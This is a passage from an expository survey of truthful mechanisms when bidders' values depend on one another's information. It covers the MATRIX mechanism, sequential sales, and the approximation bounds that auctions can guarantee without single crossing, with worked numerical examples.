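Suppose a hospital can hire one expert in each of two months, and δ is ½. The work of an expert with skill s is worth 10s to the hospital and costs the expert 3. A novice has a skill of 0.2 in the first month and, after a month's practice, 0.8 in the second. Hiring the novice in both months loses 1 in the first and gains 5 in the second. The discounted total is 1.5, so hiring the novice is efficient. MATRIX pays the novice 2 in the first month and 8 in the second, so the novice's discounted earnings, net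 of costs, are also 1.5.

An expert whose skill will always be 0.2 should never get the job. Under the dynamic pivot mechanism, this expert could claim a skill of 0.9, receive the computed value of 9 and gain 6. Under MATRIX, the expert would receive only the value of 2 that the hospital actually experienced, and would lose 1.

The proof for the dynamic pivot mechanism also fails here. It relies on agent i's transfer containing the others' true values for the chosen decision. With private values, the transfer does contain them whenever the others are honest, because i's report doesn't enter their valuations. With interdependent values, the transfer would contain v_j(x, r) instead of v_j(x, θ), so reporting a false type would change the transfer directly. With the second report, the transfer contains v_j(x, θ) again.

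The proof that honesty is within-period ex post incentive compatible under MATRIX then has four main steps. Assume that everyone else is honest.

1. Consider a lie by agent i in one period only. Blackwell's single-deviation principle makes this sufficient. The penalty can only lower a liar's utility, so the proof can leave it out.
2. Add up i's expected utility from the next period onwards. The terms in W_−i from neighbouring periods cancel, which leaves δE[W(θ′) − W_−i(θ_−i′)], given the decision and the true types.
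3. Today's transfer also contains δE[W_−i(θ_−i′)], but given the reported types. The two expectations are equal. The others' future types don't depend on i's type, and peer-influenced valuations keep i's type out of what the others could achieve alone. These terms therefore cancel too.
4. What remains is the total value of the decision at the true types, minus W_−i(θ_−i). An honest report maximizes it.

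An honest agent expects W(θ) − W_−i(θ_−i), as in the dynamic pivot mechanism. This is never negative because the organiser can still choose any group that leaves i out. However, the organiser may run a deficit. In the example, the hospital pays the expert's cost of 3 each month. The organiser keeps 1 in the first month and has to add 5 in the second.

Efficiency and truthfulness are possible under weaker assumptions than those of Nath and colleagues, who say they don't know whether theirs are the minimum. If the organiser drops both terms in W_−i from the transfer, each agent's expected total becomes W(θ), and step 3 is no longer necessary. The result is a two-stage version of the team mechanism, and it works for any set of decisions. Nath and colleagues' assumptions are needed to charge agents for the loss they cause, as a pivot mechanism does, instead of paying everyone the total value.

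### What Nath and colleagues asked for

In their conclusion, Nath and colleagues ask whether MATRIX is the only efficient dynamic mechanism for interdependent values that is within-period ex post incentive compatible and gives agents a strict incentive to report their payoffs honestly. They note that the Green-Laffont theorem answers the corresponding question for static problems with private values, but that "such a characterization result is absent for interdependent valuations" in both static and dynamic settings. They think a full characterization would be worth having.

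MATRIX isn't the only mechanism with these properties, since other penalties work as well as the squared one. The team version and MATRIX with a fixed fee are also examples. Describing every mechanism with these properties is harder than showing that MATRIX isn't unique.

Their remark about static problems is also too broad, since Perry and Reny's 1999 result already covered one-stage auctions of identical units with one signal per bidder. With several signals per agent, there is usually no efficient one-stage mechanism to list. The gap remaining in 2015 concerned mechanisms that can use later information. Even payoffs can vary under these mechanisms, as they did in the earlier example of selling a good whose quality the buyer discovers. The organiser would be just as free to divide the gains if a new good of this kind were sold every period.

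### Using tomorrow's news

Others have found different ways to get efficiency when values are interdependent and types change. According to Zik, Wei He and Jiangtao Li (2016) make transfers depend on realized payoffs, as Mezzetti did, while Heng Liu (2018) uses correlation between agents' types. Liu makes an agent's transfer depend on what others report later. Shunya Noda (2019) also uses correlation over time, and gives conditions under which the organiser can take the whole surplus.

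The drilling example shows why later reports help. No single payment could make driller 1 report honestly, because the payment for giving up the rights had to be at least 1.4 if it had found 1.2 units of oil and at most 0.6 if it had found 0.8.

Suppose that driller 2 will test a neighbouring tract next month. The test will come out well with probability 0.7 if driller 1's field holds 1.2 units, and with probability 0.3 if it holds 0.8. If driller 1 reports 1.2 and gives up the rights, the seller can pay 2.5 if the later test comes out well and charge 0.5 if it doesn't. Ignoring the month's delay, this is worth

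0.7 × 2.5 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 1.6

to driller 1 after finding 1.2 units, and

0.3 × 2.5 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.4

after finding 0.8. Honesty is best in both cases.

This is a side bet like those of Crémer and McLean. In a one-shot problem, such a bet can't make honesty ex post incentive compatible, because an agent who knows everyone's type knows how the bet will turn out. Here, though, driller 1 could know every current type and still be unsure about next month's test, so the bet can satisfy the within-period condition.

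The method shares the drawbacks of Crémer and McLean's bets, and driller 2 also needs a reason to report the later test honestly. It cannot be used in the last period, because there is no later report to bet on. The transfers are also not unique. The seller could instead pay 3 after a good test and charge 1 after a bad one. These transfers are worth 1.8 to driller 1 after a finding of 1.2 units and 0.2 after a finding of 0.8. The decisions are the same, but an honest driller 1 who has found 1.2 units expects 0.2 more than under the earlier transfers.

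### Selling before the buyer knows everything

In Zik's *Efficient Allocation with Informational Externalities*, the seller gains an advantage by starting early, when the buyer has only part of their information. The mechanism requires neither observed payoffs nor correlated signals.

Suppose a government may sell a plant to a firm that would then have a monopoly. Tests of marginal cost and fixed cost give results a and b, each between 0 and 10, with higher results meaning lower costs. The plant is worth a + b to the firm. Lower marginal costs also reduce prices, which is worth another a to consumers, so a sale is worth 2a + b in total. Keeping the plant is worth 15.

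If the firm has done both tests, no efficient truthful mechanism exists. A firm with results of 3 and 8 values the plant at 11, as does a firm with results of 7 and 4, but only the second sale is efficient. Suppose instead that the government approaches the firm after the marginal cost test and offers a menu of options to buy the plant later. If b is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10, these are three of the options on the menu:

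| Result of the marginal cost test | Fee now | Price later | The firm buys if b is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.025 | 12 | 9 |
| 5 | 0.625 | 10 | 5 |
| 7 | 2.025 | 8 | 1 |

A firm with a better first result is more likely to buy, so it will pay more now for a lower price later. Each firm chooses the option meant for it, and the sale goes ahead exactly when 2a + b is more than 15.

The order of the tests matters. Zik requires the ratio of the first signal's effect to the second's to be larger for the gain from a sale than for the buyer's own valuation. In the example, these ratios are 2 and 1. If the firm tested its fixed cost first, an efficient mechanism would have to set higher prices for the firms that most want low ones. Zik proves that, in this order, a sequential mechanism does no better than the best one-shot mechanism.

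Zik extends the idea to two buyers with linear valuations and two signals each. Efficiency in a one-shot auction with independent signals would require each buyer's signals to have exactly the same relative weights in both valuations. A sequential auction can be efficient if each buyer's first signal has at least as much relative weight in their own valuation as in the rival's, which is true for a substantial set of valuations. When full efficiency cannot be achieved, a sequential version of Bikhchandani's auction can often sell the item when the original would not.

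Reporting the first signal honestly is best for a buyer only on average over that buyer's own second signal, so buyers and seller must agree on the second signal's probabilities. But buyers don't need to know how the other buyers' signals are distributed.

The transfers are also close to unique in the plant example. If a firm's purchase depends on the second test, the later price must make the firm indifferent between buying and not buying at the result where the sale becomes efficient. The envelope argument then gives the rate at which the fee must rise with a. The government can add the same fixed amount to every fee or collect the fees later, but it can't change how the firm's expected payoff varies with the first test unless it changes the decisions.

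## Truthful auctions that are only approximately efficient, 2014 to 2026

If single crossing fails and a seller has to choose the winner and set the payments at the same time, the item must sometimes go to a bidder who doesn't value it most. Computer scientists have asked how large the loss has to be. They keep ex post incentive compatibility and compare the value an auction achieves with the highest valuation among the bidders. For example, an auction guarantees a factor of 4 if it achieves at least a quarter of the highest valuation at every combination of signals, however unlikely. If the auction uses a lottery, its value is averaged over the lottery's outcomes.

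Early work in this style, such as a 2014 paper by Shuchi Chawla, Hu Fu and Anna Karlin, was about revenue and still assumed single crossing. In *Interdependent Values without Single-Crossing* (2018), Eden, Feldman and colleagues dropped that assumption and studied total value instead of revenue.

### Which rules can be made truthful

Suppose a single item is for sale, each bidder has one signal, and the seller knows the valuation functions. Fix the signals of everyone except bidder i. Let q(s) be i's chance of winning after reporting s, t(s) the average transfer to i, and v(s) the item's worth to i if s is i's true signal. For any two signals a and b, honesty requires

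q(a)v(a) + t(a) ≥ q(b)v(a) + t(b)

q(b)v(b) + t(b) ≥ q(a)v(b) + t(a).

Adding the two conditions gives

[q(a) − q(b)][v(a) − v(b)] ≥ 0.

If i's valuation rises with i's own signal, a higher signal can therefore never reduce i's chance of winning. A rule with this property for every bidder is *monotone*, and suitable transfers make any monotone rule truthful. When signals vary continuously, the envelope argument gives

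t_i(θ) = −q_i(θ)v_i(θ) + ∫₀^θ_i q_i(s, θ_−i)(∂v_i/∂θ_i)(s, θ_−i) ds + h_i(θ_−i).

Without a lottery, and with h_i at zero, this is the pricing rule of the generalized Vickrey auction.

Eden and colleagues credit this characterization to Tim Roughgarden and Inbal Talgam-Cohen in 2016. Loiseau, Mauras and Xu (2026), in *Complexity of Auctions with Interdependence*, extended it to valuations that can fall as a signal rises. A bidder's chance of winning must then be non-decreasing in the bidder's valuation instead of the signal. Both papers use discrete signals, which leave some freedom in the transfers, as in the example of the bidder whose value is either 0 or 10.

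In these auctions, an allocation rule can be made truthful if and only if it is monotone. This characterization covers truthful rules in general, whereas the Green-Laffont proof starts from the efficient decision and works out the transfers. The seller can start from any monotone rule, but the efficient rule may not be monotone. If it isn't, the seller has to choose among rules that are not fully efficient, and one may be more efficient than another at some signals and less efficient at others.

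### An auction that loses nine tenths of the value

Suppose only bidder 1 has private information, a signal that is either low or high:

| Bidder 1's signal | Worth to bidder 1 | Worth to bidder 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 1 |
| High | 11 | 110 |

Without a lottery, bidder 1 has to win when the signal is low, or the auction achieves only 1 out of 10. By monotonicity, bidder 1 must also win when the signal is high, and the auction then achieves only 11 out of 110. The best possible factor is therefore 10, and more extreme numbers would make it as large as we like.

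(In the original example by Eden and colleagues, the item is worth the same to bidder 1 in both cases. A price of exactly that amount would leave bidder 1 with no reason to lie, so the argument needs bidder 1's valuation to rise at least slightly.)

Tossing a coin does much better, averaging 5.5 when the signal is low and 60.5 when it is high. Both are 55% of the highest valuation, which is the most any truthful auction can guarantee.

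With n bidders, picking a winner at random guarantees an expected value of at least 1/n of the maximum, and without further assumptions that is about the best a seller can do. Suppose ten bidders each have a signal of 0 or 1. The item is worth 1 to a bidder if all nine rivals have a signal of 1, and nothing otherwise. A bidder whose own signal is 1 values it a tiny amount more. When all ten signals are 1, at least one bidder has a chance of winning of at most one tenth. If that bidder's signal were 0 instead, the bidder would still value the item at 1 and the others would value it at almost nothing. By monotonicity, the bidder's chance of winning could not be any higher than before, so the auction would achieve only about a tenth of the possible value. Eden and colleagues show that knowing the probabilities of the signals doesn't help the seller.

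### Approximate single crossing

A small failure of single crossing need not cause a large loss. Valuations are *c-single-crossing* if a change in a bidder's signal never moves a rival's valuation more than c times as much as the bidder's own. Exact single crossing is the case c = 1. In the earlier drilling example, each additional unit of oil is worth 2 to driller 1 and 3 to driller 2, so c is 1.5.

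Suppose the signal of the bidder with the highest valuation rises. A rival's valuation may overtake that bidder's, but it can never be more than c times as high, because it started lower and rose at most c times as much. For example, letting driller 1 keep the rights to every field larger than half a unit always loses less than a factor of 1.5. A field of 10 units is worth 19 to driller 1 and 28 to driller 2.

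With two bidders, this idea gives an auction without lotteries that guarantees a factor of c. The seller starts from the lowest pair of signals and assigns the item to the bidder with the higher valuation. That bidder must also win with any higher signal, so the seller assigns them the item in those cases too. The seller then raises the other bidder's signal by one step and repeats the procedure.

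With more bidders, these commitments can conflict. Bidder 1 may have to win when only bidder 2's signal is high, and bidder 2 may have to win when only bidder 1's signal is high. Monotonicity would then require both to win when both signals are high. Eden and colleagues found a case with three bidders in which no auction without lotteries guarantees a factor of c. Their general auction without lotteries guarantees a factor of (n − 1)c for n bidders. Adding the bidders in random order improves this to 2c if each signal matters less when the others are higher.

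### An exact condition for two bidders

Approximate single crossing is sufficient to guarantee that a truthful auction can be approximately efficient, but Loiseau and colleagues show that it isn't necessary. They give a necessary and sufficient condition for two bidders.

Suppose valuations rise with signals, and consider two combinations of signals, A and B. Bidder 1's signal is at least as high in B as in A, and bidder 2's is at most as high. If the seller always sells the item, monotonicity requires bidder 1 to be at least as likely to win in B as in A. Let a be bidder 2's valuation in A as a fraction of the highest valuation there, and b the same fraction for bidder 1 in B. If both are below 1, efficiency requires bidder 1 to win in A and bidder 2 to win in B, which violates monotonicity.

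Without a lottery, the best the seller can guarantee across A and B is the larger of a and b. With one, bidder 1 should win with the same probability p in both, which achieves p + (1 − p)a of the highest valuation in A and (1 − p) + pb in B. Choosing p to make these equal gives a fraction of

(1 − ab)/(2 − a − b).

Loiseau and colleagues prove that the worst such pair determines the best guarantee for the whole auction. In the example above, a and b are both 0.1, so the best guarantee is 0.1 without a lottery and 0.55 with one.

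Lotteries are much less useful for hiring a contractor at the lowest cost. If the wrong contractor would cost ten times as much as the right one in both A and B, the best lottery costs 5.5 times the minimum on average. This factor grows without limit as the ratio between the two costs rises, because a coin toss picks the wrong contractor half the time.

With more bidders, the best lottery becomes hard to compute. It is the solution to a linear program, which can be solved in time polynomial in the size of the table of valuations. But with ten bidders and ten possible signals for each, that table covers ten billion combinations of signals. Finding the outcome for even one set of reports can require looking up a number of valuations proportional to the number of combinations.

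Without lotteries, a good rule is hard to find even when running time is measured against the size of the table. With four bidders, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always distinguish cases where some truthful auction is fully efficient from cases where every truthful auction loses more than a factor of, say, 100. The cases used in the proof are hard because they contain many ties for the highest valuation, which must be broken consistently. The question is still open for three bidders.

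### Signals with diminishing effects

A second good survey of an oil tract usually changes a company's estimate less than the first. Similarly, a valuation satisfies *submodularity over signals* if a given rise in any one signal adds no more to it when the other signals are higher than when they are lower. Sums of signals satisfy this condition, as does a valuation equal to the highest signal. The neighbours' workshop in the earlier example violates it, because each neighbour's skill is useful only in combination with the other's.

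Eden and co-authors introduced the condition to auctions of this kind in 2019. Lu, Sun and Zhou (2022), in *Better Approximation for Interdependent SOS Valuations*, describe their auction, which guarantees a factor of 4 without any form of single crossing:

1. The seller assigns each bidder to group A or group B by tossing a coin. Bidders in A can't win.
2. For each bidder in B, the seller computes a valuation from that bidder's signal and the signals in A, setting all other signals to their lowest level.
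3. The bidder in B with the highest computed valuation wins.

A bidder in B who reports a higher signal raises only their own computed valuation, so the rule is monotone. The bidder with the highest true valuation is in B half of the time. When they are, submodularity ensures that a random half of the other signals preserves at least half of that valuation on average. The winner's expected valuation is therefore at least a quarter of the highest valuation.

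This auction does best when the two highest valuations are close. Lu and colleagues combine it with one that does best when they are far apart, in which a bidder's chance of winning is

½ × (1 − M_−i/M).

Here M is the highest valuation, and M_−i is the highest valuation among the other bidders when i's signal is at its lowest. Under submodularity, these chances never add up to more than 1. An auction that uses this rule about 21% of the time, and otherwise uses a version of the random split with slightly more bidders in A, guarantees a factor of 3.315.

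No truthful auction can guarantee a factor below 2. The example with valuations of 10, 1, 11 and 110 satisfies submodularity because only one signal varies. With more extreme numbers, the best lottery achieves barely more than half of the optimal welfare. In March 2026, Loiseau and colleagues still give 2 and 3.315 as the lower and upper bounds on the best achievable factor, and report that it is exactly 2 for two bidders.

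Submodularity also helps when agents have several signals each, a setting where exact efficiency is generally impossible. For auctions of several objects with separable valuations, the 2019 paper again guarantees an approximation factor of 4.

In some of these auctions, bidders would be honest even if they knew how the lottery would turn out. The random split that guarantees a factor of 4 and the random order that guarantees 2c both have this property, because every possible draw gives a truthful auction. In general, though, a monotone rule with a lottery makes an honest report best only on average over the lottery, and a bidder who knew the result might prefer to lie. With two bidders, or two possible signals per bidder, the seller can always avoid this by drawing at random from auctions that are each truthful without a lottery. Loiseau and colleagues show that this isn't always possible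 with at least three bidders and at least three possible signals per bidder.

### When the seller doesn't know the valuation functions

An oil company's production costs are private, like its survey results, and a seller who doesn't know those costs can't compute the company's valuation. In *Private Interdependent Valuations*, Eden, Goldner and Zheng (2021) let bidders report both a signal and a valuation function. Unlike Dasgupta and Maskin's contingent bids, these reports don't require bidders to know one another's valuation functions.

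Monotonicity in the signal is then no longer enough, because a bidder could understate their signal to make the item look less valuable to rivals, while reporting a more favourable valuation function to keep their own computed valuation high. With the others' reports fixed, a bidder's chance of winning may therefore depend on their own report only through their computed valuation, and must never fall as that valuation rises. This condition is sufficient for truthfulness, and necessary apart from exceptions that have probability zero.

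Single crossing no longer guarantees that an auction does better than a random choice. Suppose the item is worth the product of all the signals to each of n bidders, and every signal is 1. Some bidder wins with a chance of at most 1/n. Now suppose this bidder instead has a signal of 0 and values the item at 0.5 plus their own signal. Their valuation has fallen from 1 to 0.5, so their chance of winning can't be higher than before. But the product is now zero, so nobody else values the item. Single crossing holds in both cases, yet the only bidder who values the item in the second case wins with a chance of at most 1/n.

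Under submodularity, the 2021 paper guarantees an approximation factor that grows with the square of the logarithm of the number of bidders. The guarantee is weak for auctions of realistic size. With 1,000 bidders, the bound in the proof is roughly a thousandth of the highest valuation, which is about what picking a bidder at random guarantees.

Eden, Feldman and colleagues (2023), in *Constant Approximation for Private Interdependent Valuations*, replaced this with a factor of 5.55 for any number of bidders. Their auction first identifies as candidates all bidders whose valuation exceeds what every rival's would be if the bidder's own signal were at its lowest level. The bidder with the highest valuation is always a candidate, and any other candidate must have a signal that raises the highest valuation. If at most d signals can do that, there are at most d + 1 candidates, and the seller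 can let each win with probability 1/(d + 1).

Under submodularity, every signal may affect a valuation slightly, so every bidder could be a candidate. But the losses from lowering each signal separately add up to no more than the valuation, so only a few signals can have a large effect. The seller therefore rounds valuations down to a randomly placed scale on which each step is twice the one before, and breaks ties in random order. This leaves at most four candidates on average. Rounding loses a further factor of about 1.39, so the overall approximation factor is about 4 × 1.39, or 5.55. If valuations can also fall as signals rise, the factor is 8.32.

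Eden, Feldman and colleagues (2024), in *Private Interdependent Valuations*, improved 5.55 to 5. The main results for a single item are now:

| Valuation functions | Condition | Best factor found | No auction can guarantee less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | None | n | n |
| Known | Submodularity | 3.315 | 2 |
| Private | Single crossing | n | n |
| Private | Submodularity | 5 | 2 |
| Private | At most d signals can lower a valuation | d + 1 | d + 1 |

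### Trade without outside money

Approximation is harder when the item already has an owner and the buyer's payment must equal what the seller receives. Requiring honesty to be best ex post can then rule out all voluntary trade, so *Interdependent Bilateral Trade* only requires honesty to be best on average. It studies whether a mechanism can guarantee a fixed fraction of the highest possible average value to the item's final owner.

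In its model, signals are independent and each person's valuation is the sum of a part that depends on their own signal and a part that depends on the other's. The answer depends on how much of each person's average valuation comes from their own signal:

| Seller's own share | Buyer's own share | What a mechanism can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| All | All | A fixed fraction (private values) |
| None | None | Half |
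| All | β | A fraction proportional to β, or a fixed fraction under single crossing |
| None | β | A fraction at least proportional to 1 − β |
| Some | All or none | No fixed fraction in general |

If neither person's signal affects their own valuation, a simple rule achieves at least half of the best average value. The seller keeps the item if their average valuation is higher than the buyer's, and otherwise sells it at a price between the two averages. Suppose the item is worth 40 to the seller on average and 60 to the buyer. Both will accept a price of 50 whatever their signals, and the buyer's 60 is more than half of the best average value, which can't exceed the sum of the two averages, 100.

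When signals do matter, agreeing to trade reveals information. A buyer who accepts a price probably has a high signal, so the item is also worth more to the seller than the seller had thought, and the seller may refuse to trade. This can prevent any fixed guarantee even under single crossing, for example when both valuations depend only on the buyer's signal. In that case, suitable transfers make the efficient rule truthful, but they require outside money.

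These failures require valuations that respond very unevenly to signals. If every part of both valuations is linear in the signals, a single posted price guarantees a fixed fraction of the best average value. If the parts are polynomials of degree at most k, a mechanism can guarantee an average value within a factor proportional to k² of the best, and in some cases no mechanism can guarantee better than a factor proportional to k.
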